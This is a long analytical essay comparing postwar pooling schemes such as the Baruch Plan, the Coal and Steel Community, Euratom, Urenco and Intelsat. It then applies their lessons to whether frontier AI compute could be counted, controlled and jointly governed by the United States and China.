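The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Governments and firms could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as producing tracers for medicine. Cheating would be much easier to recognise, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The scheme also relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so the Authority would have one essential material to guard.

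A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants doubted that guards could stop it. They wanted to spread the plants among countries so that a seizure would warn the others, which would have similar plants within their own borders.

An expiring advantage pushes a government towards a deal only if the government believes it is expiring. The plan required the United States to give up its monopoly of atomic weapons. The consultants argued that the monopoly could not last and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Monnet reasoned similarly about German steel, but he expected France to lose its hold within weeks or months. Many American officials thought they had plenty of time. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed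 that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The veto and the order of steps

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as American representative, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The United Nations Charter let each of the five great powers veto punishment by the Security Council. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) wanted no veto to protect governments that broke the atomic agreement. He warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debate.

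Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Zaidi and Dafoe think the argument over the veto mattered less than it seemed, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war.

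The order of steps was harder to settle. Baruch wanted the Authority to begin by surveying the world's uranium. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while the United States still held its bombs and factories, and the United States could then have stopped the process. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the United States wanted to see the Soviet Union's only two cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Those cards were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium supplies. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the United States would have disarmed before a reliable system of checks existed.

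France had also kept its controls in place while it negotiated, but Adenauer could accept this because West Germany was already under them and the pool was the quickest way to end them. The Soviet Union was under no such controls, and in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb.

The Soviet papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that Moscow was mainly competing for public opinion. In October 1946 the scientific adviser Dmitri Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for inspection within the Security Council system, where his government had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

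On 30 December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing the American plan by ten votes to none (Kihss, *1946*, dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history, describes it as a dead letter by early 1947.

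Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. One was a conflict between openness and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. American support was also weak, because the army was shrinking and officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Better diplomacy would probably not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong.

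Later events give some support to the last suggestion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. But the superpowers used the treaty mainly to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and did not put their own under anyone else's control.

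### A joint army, 1950 to 1954

The European Defence Community is the most useful comparison because it closely resembled the Coal and Steel Community. The same six states negotiated it, Monnet designed it, and the United States backed it. Its institutions were also close copies, with a Commissariat in place of the High Authority. But it would have pooled the six states' soldiers instead of their coal and steel.

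René Pleven, the French prime minister, proposed the European Defence Community in October 1950, after the United States asked its allies to let West Germany rearm. German troops would serve in a European army instead of a German one. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed the treaty in May 1952. West Germany and the Benelux countries ratified it, while Italy waited for France. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to drop the treaty without a full debate.

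The historian Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons why France rejected the European Defence Community treaty. The Soviet threat seemed to recede after Stalin died and the Korean War ended in 1953. The French election of 1951 strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed the treaty. The treaty also became less attractive to France during the negotiations. Pleven's original plan discriminated against West Germany, but the Germans won the right to their own defence ministry and had the single commissioner, who would probably have been French, replaced with a group.

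Polls reported in *An Uncommon Community* (Dwan 1996), a study of French policy towards the project, do not support Mourlon-Druol's further claim that the French public was deeply opposed to it. Between 1951 and 1955 supporters usually outnumbered opponents by about 42% to 24%, with a third undecided. Even in July 1954, 36% were for and 31% against. Hostility was strongest among politicians.

Dwan thinks France both proposed the European army and later rejected it because its leaders wanted a leading place in the Western alliance. In 1950 the army looked like a way to get that place without letting West Germany rearm as an equal. By 1954 leading powers had nuclear weapons, and officials in Paris thought France could not develop its own under the treaty. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France agreed and asked for a study of France's nuclear options. France tested a bomb in 1960.

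On this reading, the treaty failed because it did not adequately compensate France, the stronger side. West Germany had no army to give up, while France would have had to merge most of its forces in Europe and perhaps lose the chance to build a nuclear bomb. In return, France would have gained some control over German soldiers, but the Germans had already negotiated part of that control away.

France also had a better alternative to pooling than it had in 1950. Dwan shows that before the vote, French diplomats in London had obtained an outline of British government ideas for replacing the treaty. French military chiefs had already suggested enlarging an existing alliance with Britain so that West Germany could rearm under limits. Governments agreed on much the same arrangement that October, and West Germany joined NATO in 1955. Mourlon-Druol finds this ironic, because West Germany gained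 more through NATO than it would have under the treaty. But France kept its own army, and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent.

American pressure did not save the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty, and by the summer of 1954 American help looked, in Dwan's phrase, like "the kiss of death". *French Commission Votes Against E.D.C. Plan*, a June 1954 newspaper report in Papers Past, describes a parliamentary commission voting against the treaty five days after Secretary of State Dulles had repeated his warnings. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* adds that many deputies resented being told what to do.

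Some scholars now think a weaker American guarantee could revive the project. ALCIDE (2025), a group of lawyers, historians, economists and policymakers, proposed the old treaty as a benchmark for European defence because Europe's reliance on the United States had become "increasingly untenable". If they are right, losing a protector can also push states to pool, but none of the six cases tests this because American protection was growing or steady in all of them.

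### Euratom, 1957: sole rights on paper

In 1957 the six took up Monnet's idea of an atomic pool and signed a treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. They wanted to share the cost of nuclear research and to secure fuel for power stations.

Euratom has less control over nuclear fuel in practice than its treaty suggests. The treaty gives its Supply Agency the sole right to sign contracts for nuclear fuel from inside or outside the Community, but from 1960 the Agency let power companies and suppliers negotiate directly and then send it the contract to sign. Euratom also owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil industries, but this changes little because anyone who has properly obtained the material has an unlimited right to use it.

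France went further and argued that the supply rules had lapsed after seven years because the Council had not carried out the review the treaty called for. In 1971 the Court of Justice held that the rules were still in force. France had already been making contracts without the Agency, and even after the judgment the Agency still mostly approved deals that others had made.

Governments kept weapons out of Euratom. The French government promised its parliament in 1956 that Euratom would not stop France from building a bomb, and the treaty exempts material for defence from Euratom's inspections. The six member states also discussed building a joint plant to enrich uranium, which France wanted. The United States offered enriched uranium at a price the plant could not match, so the others lost interest and France built its own.

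Euratom's inspectors still check civil nuclear material across the European Union. Inspection worked better than the treaty's fuel monopoly, perhaps because it did not threaten anyone's business. Power companies could show their records and still buy from whichever supplier they liked.

### Urenco, 1970: a veto that stops action

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Most power reactors need uranium with 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Enrichment raises the share, for example by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier atoms outwards. The same machines can supply a power station or a bomb, depending on how long the operators keep enriching.

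By the late 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each developed centrifuges. All three wanted reactor fuel that did not depend on the United States, and building an industry alone would have been expensive for each of them. Other countries were also nervous about West Germany enriching uranium by itself. In March 1970 the three governments signed a treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, to develop and use the technology together. They created Urenco, owned in equal thirds by a British, a Dutch and a German shareholder.

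A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the company. Its decisions on exports, secrecy and the transfer of technology must be unanimous.

Each government therefore has a veto, and a blocked decision at Urenco means that nobody may export the technology, including the government that wants to. The veto France won in 1966, by contrast, left the other governments free to act alone. In the late 1970s, objections in the Dutch parliament held up Urenco's plans to supply Brazil, and the British and Germans had to negotiate. Urenco has pooled control over whether its members may share the technology, but no majority can order a member to act.

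Government supervision did not prevent theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs.

### Intelsat, 1964: a leader that kept its majority

In the early 1960s only the United States could build and launch commercial communications satellites. It could have run an international service by itself, but a satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and in most countries a state telephone monopoly controlled the other end. The US government also wanted a single worldwide system under American leadership before Europe or the Soviet Union could build rivals.

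In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries set up what became Intelsat. Members owned the satellites jointly, and they paid for the system and voted in proportion to their shares. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for this purpose, which also managed the system. Comsat started with 61%, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared 8.5%. Newcomers could take up to 17%, with every existing share shrinking in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%).

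Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points, which came to 73.5% at the start. Comsat could block any of them because the other members together had only 39%. Western Europe could also block them if it stayed united, because Comsat and the non-European members together had only 69.5%.

In 1964, members agreed to temporary terms and to negotiate permanent ones later. The new agreements took effect in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40%, so the others could outvote the United States. Comsat's role as manager ended later in the decade. The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

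The United States gave up less than this suggests, because its military satellites, rockets and satellite manufacturers stayed outside the pool. When France and West Germany built a satellite called Symphonie, Washington agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

### The six cases against the seven conditions

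| Condition | Coal and Steel Community | Atomic plans | Joint army | Euratom | Urenco | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expiring advantage | Yes: France was losing its hold on German steel | Partly: the planners expected the monopoly to end, but many officials saw no hurry | Yes: France could not block German rearmament for long | Partly: France was ahead, but West Germany could catch up | Partly: all three had centrifuges, so no lead was safe | Yes: others could build rival satellites |
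| 2. Compensation for the stronger side | Yes: West Germany got equal status and an end to Allied controls | No: American officials trusted the bomb more than a treaty | No: France was offered too little for its army and a possible bomb | Partly: France kept its weapons work but got no joint enrichment plant | Not needed: the three had equal shares | Yes: the United States got a majority and the manager's job |
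| 3. Mutual dependence | Partly: France needed German coal, but West Germany bought hardly any French ore | No: each side could build bombs alone | Partly: the allies wanted German troops and Bonn wanted sovereignty | No: members could buy fuel from the United States | Partly: sharing cut costs, but each had its own technology | Yes: satellites needed foreign ground stations |
| 4. Outside sponsor | Yes: the United States pressed for a deal and protected the members | No: no stronger power stood above the two rivals | Yes: American pressure was stronger than in 1950 | Yes: the United States backed it and sold it fuel | Partly: the United States protected all three but did not press them | No: the strongest power was itself a member |
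| 5. Countable industry | Partly: officials could count tonnes but not secret discounts | Partly: uranium is traceable, but Moscow would not admit inspectors | Yes: soldiers and bases are hard to hide | Yes: inspectors can weigh and track the material | Yes: there were only a few declared plants | Yes: there were few satellites, and operators metered the traffic |
| 6. Power over the owners | Partly: the Allies could break up Ruhr companies, but firms later broke price rules | Yes: governments ran the programmes | Yes: governments commanded the armies | Partly: companies went on arranging their own fuel | Yes: two governments held shares and the third licensed its firms | Yes: Congress had set up Comsat, and states ran most of the others |
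| 7. Limits on what is given up | Yes: it covered two industries, and the Council could block quotas | No: it had wide powers and no veto over punishment | No: it covered most forces in Europe for fifty years | Yes: weapons stayed outside | Yes: it covered one technology, with vetoes and a right to leave after ten years | Yes: it covered civil traffic on temporary terms |
| Outcome | Lasted fifty years | Never created | Rejected in 1954 | Still exists | Still operates | Run by governments until 2001 |

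### Which conditions mattered?

The clearest difference in the table is that all four lasting pools limited what their members gave up, while both failures involved giving up much more. The limits included narrow scope, vetoes and temporary terms. A right to leave early was not essential, since the Coal and Steel Community lasted without one.

Compensation for the stronger side also separates the cases well. Where one member of a lasting pool clearly had more to lose, it got something it wanted in return. But compensation overlaps with limits on the pool's scope, since France's main reward for joining Euratom was that its weapons stayed outside. Leaving out whatever a state cares about most is probably the easiest way to compensate it.

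All the lasting pools covered something officials could count, at least roughly, and had some power over the owners. But the joint army met both conditions and still failed. These conditions are probably necessary for a pool to work, but they do little to bring one about.

An expiring advantage was clearest in the Coal and Steel Community and Intelsat, where one state made an early offer to get better terms than it could expect later. It was weaker in Euratom and Urenco, whose members mostly wanted to share costs. France also had an expiring advantage when it proposed the joint army, which never formed. An expiring advantage therefore seems to explain when a leading state makes an offer more than it explains whether the pool forms.

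Mutual dependence and outside pressure both look unnecessary. Euratom lasted without much mutual dependence between its members, though it also did little. The members of Urenco and Intelsat needed no pressure to sign, while strong American pressure failed to create the joint army.

The fourth condition should be split in two. States can form a pool without a sponsor that presses for a deal, but no case shows them doing so without a common protector or some other reason not to fear each other. The United States protected every member of the Coal and Steel Community, Euratom and Urenco, and most of Intelsat's founders. The only attempt to create a pool between rivals who might fight each other, the atomic plan of 1946, failed.

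What states tried to pool may explain the outcomes more simply than any of the seven conditions. The two failures would have pooled weapons or soldiers. The four successes pooled things that contribute to military power, such as steel and reactor fuel, or that mostly do not, such as telephone calls, and none included a member's own weapons. If this difference separates the cases, the limits in the table may just be how governments kept their means of defence out of the pool.

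### How far can six cases be trusted?

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The cases are also not independent. Monnet was involved in three of them, the same six states negotiated those three, and the United States played a large part in nearly all. We can learn a lot from these cases about relations between the United States and Western Europe after the Second World War, but less about other places and times.

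These cases are also all famous. Governments have probably discussed many other pools that never reached a public proposal, and those would be the best evidence of what stops a pool from forming. Adding them could make the successes look even more unusual, or show that some failures met every condition in the table.

The reasoning also risks being circular, because the seven conditions came partly from studying the Coal and Steel Community, which meets most of them. Compensation is especially easy to infer from the outcome, since we can always find something a state gained if it signed, or say it was offered too little if it refused. To avoid this, we need evidence of what governments wanted before they decided. The French nuclear papers from August 1954 are good evidence of this, but the judgments on Euratom and Urenco rest more on outcomes.

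Zaidi and Dafoe raise a similar problem about 1946. A single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they recommend studying how people made decisions along the way. They also warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

### Has a leading state ever shared an industry freely?

West Germany was the largest steel producer of the six in 1950, but it had been defeated and was occupied. France had the strongest military of the six in 1954 and was under American protection, but it rejected the European Defence Community. Britain was the only member of Urenco with nuclear weapons, but it did not lead the world in enrichment and relied on American protection. The United States led the world in atomic energy in 1946 and offered to share it, but only on terms that would have let it keep its lead until the new system was working. Nobody can know whether the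 Senate would have ratified a treaty if Stalin had accepted the offer.

Intelsat comes closest to a case of a leading state giving up control without having been defeated or occupied, or relying on a protector. The United States still led the satellite industry in 1973, when it agreed to let other members outvote it on how to run the joint system. By then it had spent nine years building that system while holding a majority of the votes, and losing a vote on a new satellite or on charges would not have put its rockets, factories or military satellites at risk.

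## Can frontier AI be counted and controlled as coal and steel were?

Frontier AI only partly meets the fifth and sixth conditions, a countable industry and power over its owners. Its chips are almost as easy to find as a steelworks, but their output is much harder to track, and most of the chips belong to private companies that are not under military occupation.

### What could an inspector count?

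An inspector at a steelworks in 1953 could watch the furnaces and weigh the steel that left by rail. Each tonne went to one customer, and a tonne made in 1953 was about as useful to an arms factory as a tonne made in 1950.

Chips are physical objects too, and the ones that matter most sit together in very large buildings. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. *Trends in AI* (2026), a data page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip from the American company Nvidia, and analysts use it as a unit because newer chips do more work than older ones.

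A training run is a long computation with no physical product to weigh. The same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, so an inspector in the building would need the operator's records to know which they were doing. Model weights are even harder to control, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, and the owner may not notice.

| Thing to count | Can outsiders find it? | Does the count keep its meaning? | How it escapes |
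|---|---|---|---|
| Tonne of steel | Yes, at the mill | Yes | Unrecorded sales |
| Chip | Yes in a large data centre, but not in a crate | Partly, because newer chips do more | Smuggling |
| Training run | Only with the operator's records | Partly, because the same result needs less compute each year | Splitting it between sites, or copying a stronger model's answers |
| Copied weights | Rarely | No, because one file can become thousands | Theft or publication |

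### The case for compute

The fullest argument for counting chips came in February 2024 from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the three technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to share, and one person's use does not stop anyone else's. Compute differs in four ways:

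- Large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.
- A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, which is much harder to do with an idea.
- Officials can measure and report amounts of computing power.
- A handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips, including design and fabrication.

Sastry and colleagues described several ways to use these properties, though they disagreed about which were desirable. Governments could keep an international register of chips or make developers report large training runs. They could also limit how many chips can be linked together, or require several parties to approve a risky run before it starts.

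The proposal partly resembles the American atomic plan of 1946, which relied on uranium being essential for producing atomic energy. Sastry and colleagues discussed the comparison in an appendix. But the energy in a kilogram of uranium is fixed, whereas a chip does more useful work whenever engineers improve the software that runs on it. They listed such progress among the weaknesses of their proposal, along with evasion and small specialised models that might be dangerous without much compute.

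Their point about concentrated supply has held up well. A few American companies still design most advanced chips, and China has not closed the gap. Even assuming that China's Huawei makes far more chips than public estimates suggest, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that it would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

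Measurement has proved more awkward. In the third quarter of 2026 the American company Broadcom shipped about 65% more of one type of AI chip than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A register that listed only the number of chips would have missed much of the growth. Counting operations per second instead does not fully solve the problem, because memory and the links between chips matter as well. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

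Counting chips would also cover a lot of computing power that nobody intends to pool. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

### Missing chips

The best test of whether governments can keep track of chips is the American attempt to keep them out of China, which began in 2022 and has let large numbers through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute, and more than SpaceXAI, the owner of Colossus 2, was using at the end of 2025.

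The lower figure is close to what indictments and press investigations have documented. The higher one allows for undetected smuggling. After three years of enforcement, careful outsiders can estimate the number of leaked chips only to within a factor of five or six. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, ranged even more widely, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone.

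China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China (Gerut 2026, Fortune). C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, traced three routes, one running directly to Chinese universities and research institutes.

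This record is weaker evidence against a pool than it looks. China never agreed to the export controls, so its officials had no duty to help enforce them and strong reasons not to. In a pool, the importing government would have promised to report what arrived. That promise might not be enough, since the six governments in the Coal and Steel Community accepted its price rules and still did little when their own firms broke them. Smuggled chips are also spread among many buyers. A few thousand in a university laboratory cannot train a frontier model, so a pool could tolerate some smuggling if it monitored the largest sites.

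### Splitting a training run, or skipping it

When Sastry and colleagues wrote, developers usually kept the chips for a training run close together, because sending data between distant sites slows the work. But Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. If developers can spread a run over more and smaller sites, inspectors will have to add up activity across those sites to recognise it as one run, because satellite photographs will not show the connection.

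Distillation is a bigger problem because it reduces the need for a large run. A company sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the answers and trains its own model on them. The stronger model's weights never leave its owner's computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example in which researchers made a smaller copy of the language model BERT that kept 97% of its abilities using 3% of the training compute. BERT was tiny by today's standards, so the saving may not carry over to frontier models.

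The American company Anthropic has said that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models in this way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for signs of such copying in company accounts. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research compute budget on final training runs. That share was about 10% at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, another Chinese company. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

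OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final runs that produced its released models. A joint body that counted only final runs would miss about nine tenths of the spending, including the experiments from which the company learned what works. A rival who learned the results of those experiments could avoid most of the cost.

Distillation leaves evidence, since Anthropic was able to count the exchanges. But that evidence is in the records of the company whose model was copied, so a joint body would need those records as well as a register of chips. Because a copied model mostly follows its source, distillation narrows the gap with the leading developers without letting anyone get ahead of them.

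### Why a fixed limit goes stale

Falling costs are the hardest problem for anyone writing a rule. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, reaching the same score costs 1/169 as much after two years.

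Suppose a treaty requires a licence for anyone who spends $1 million a year running AI models. The negotiators choose that sum because it buys a million $1 attempts at some dangerous task.

| Time since signing | Cost of one attempt | Cost of a million attempts | Attempts that $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 million |
| One year | 7.7 cents | about $77,000 | 13 million |
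| Two years | 0.6 cents | about $5,900 | 169 million |

Two years later, someone can make the same million attempts for $5,900, far below the limit. The negotiators could lower the limit to $5,900, but then they would have to license a vast number of small businesses that use AI for bookkeeping.

The rule would fail even if costs fell more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and at 5-fold, a million attempts would still cost only $40,000 after two years. A pool would most want to control the newest abilities, and Roodman and Bye found that their costs fall fastest, by about 75-fold a year at first and about 5-fold a year two years later.

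These figures are for the cost of using a trained model. The compute needed to train a model to a given level is also falling quickly, though nobody knows the rate well. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is about 10-fold a year, with a likely range from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher rate, but it tracks whichever model reached each level with the least compute, so its rate probably includes gains from copying other models. At 10-fold a year, a limit on the size of training runs would, after two years, be a hundred times too high to catch a model with the abilities it was written for.

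Yet the largest companies use the savings to train more capable models, not smaller ones, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The leaders would therefore exceed a fixed limit on training compute by a wider margin every year, while followers stayed under it with models as good as the leaders' old ones.

How useful such a limit is depends on what the pool is for. If governments want joint control of whatever is most advanced at the time, counting compute can work as long as the biggest training runs remain much bigger than the rest. If they want to keep a particular ability from becoming widely available, counting compute delays its spread by a year or two. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that in 2025 the best open models that ran on a single consumer chip trailed the frontier by a year or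 less.

One improvement would be to follow the steel quotas of the 1980s, which the Commission based on each firm's past output. A joint body for AI could base its limit on the size of the largest recent training runs and revise it every few months, if its members let it do so without a new treaty.

### Who owns the chips?

Governments in 1950 had unusual power over heavy industry. France had nationalised its coal mines, the Allies could break up the Ruhr companies, and many steelmakers were used to quotas after years in cartels. Today a few very rich private companies own most AI. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

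The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) show that frontier model developers do not always own the chips they use.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Likely range | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Mostly rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Parent company |
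| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Parent company |

When AI companies rent their computing power, a government can also put pressure on them through their suppliers. If OpenAI or Anthropic broke a rule, officials could order the cloud companies to stop supplying it, which could halt its work much as a shortage of coke could stop a steelworks. But Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

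Governments have less financial influence over these companies than France had over its steelmakers, which it could steer with cheap credit. The AI companies raise their own money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Capital spending by the big cloud companies reached $156 billion in the first quarter of the year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

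A government could not easily gain control of Anthropic by buying ordinary shares either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

On the other hand, frontier AI is easier to supervise than steel was because it has so few leading companies. The Commission had to deal with many steelmakers, including the uncooperative small mills around Brescia, whereas frontier AI has five leading developers and five cloud companies. Some of these might welcome a common rule. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its own work alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Steelmakers who feared being undercut took much the same view of quotas. Smaller developers who publish their weights would be the uncooperative ones, as the Brescia mills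 were in steel.

### What Washington and Beijing can order

American officials already have substantial legal power over chips. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has used export controls to decide which foreign buyers can get the most advanced ones, including foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

The American government has less power over the companies' own work at home. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 because of the Korean War, lets the president collect information about an industry and make firms put government orders first. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make companies report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025. For about fifteen months, the government therefore had something like the High Authority's right to demand data.

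The best-known limit on such powers comes from a steel case. In April 1952 President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he could not do this without authority from Congress. An American president who wanted AI companies to obey a joint body would probably need Congress to pass a law, since a president's order can be challenged in court or cancelled by the next president.

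Beijing faces fewer obstacles. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public AI services that could sway opinion. The Communist Party has branches inside many private firms, and state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in some of them. Chinese courts answer to the Party, so no company there could expect a ruling like the one in 1952.

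China thus comes closer than the United States to meeting the sixth condition, power over the owners. But Washington and Beijing both want their own AI companies to win, as the six governments wanted their steelmakers to. Each could probably make its companies obey a joint body, though this would be politically harder for Washington, and each would be tempted to ignore its own companies' violations.

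### Thirty-three months

The coal and steel treaty came together quickly by the standards of treaties. Ministers signed it 11 months after Schuman's proposal, and the common market for coal opened 33 months after the proposal. At the same speed, a plan announced in December 2026 would lead to a signed treaty in November 2027 and a working authority in September 2029.

Epoch AI expects the main trends in AI to continue through 2030. If they do, the compute behind frontier models will grow about 4-fold by the signing and about 80-fold by the opening. The cost of using a given level of ability would fall about 10-fold by the signing and, if the average rate held, about 1,000-fold by the opening. The second drop would be smaller if the decline slows as that level of ability gets older, as it has before. By contrast, most of the mines and furnaces of 1953 were the ones Monnet had in mind in 1950.

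These are extrapolations, and the companies are trying to exceed them. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central business plan as using AI to improve AI. Epoch AI's newsletter says it is plausible but very uncertain that this will lead to runaway progress, partly because new methods may not yield gains without ever larger amounts of compute to test them.

Data centres change more slowly than models. A list of the models that seemed dangerous when a treaty was signed would be out of date by the time the authority opened. But a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, about what a million American homes use, takes around two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028, and outsiders already know where it is. Negotiators who started in early 2027 could therefore list many of the sites that will matter when their treaty takes effect,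 and governments could start registering those sites before they had agreed on anything else.

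## Could the United States and China pool control of frontier AI?

The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI compute, so a joint authority over frontier AI would need both. In the autumn of 2026 their governments began regular talks about AI risks, but neither has offered the other any say over its AI industry. Most of the conditions that helped the six states agree to pool coal and steel in 1951 are missing or weak between the United States and China.

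### What have the two governments agreed?

President Trump has mostly described AI as a race. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Eleven days later, as he prepared to host President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

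The summit still produced two small agreements, one for a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and one for a channel through which the governments would tell each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes (2026) added, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The White House announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

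By early November Trump was more open to guardrails. On 19 November he met Xi again in Shenzhen, where they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called this a major achievement of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The same day, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

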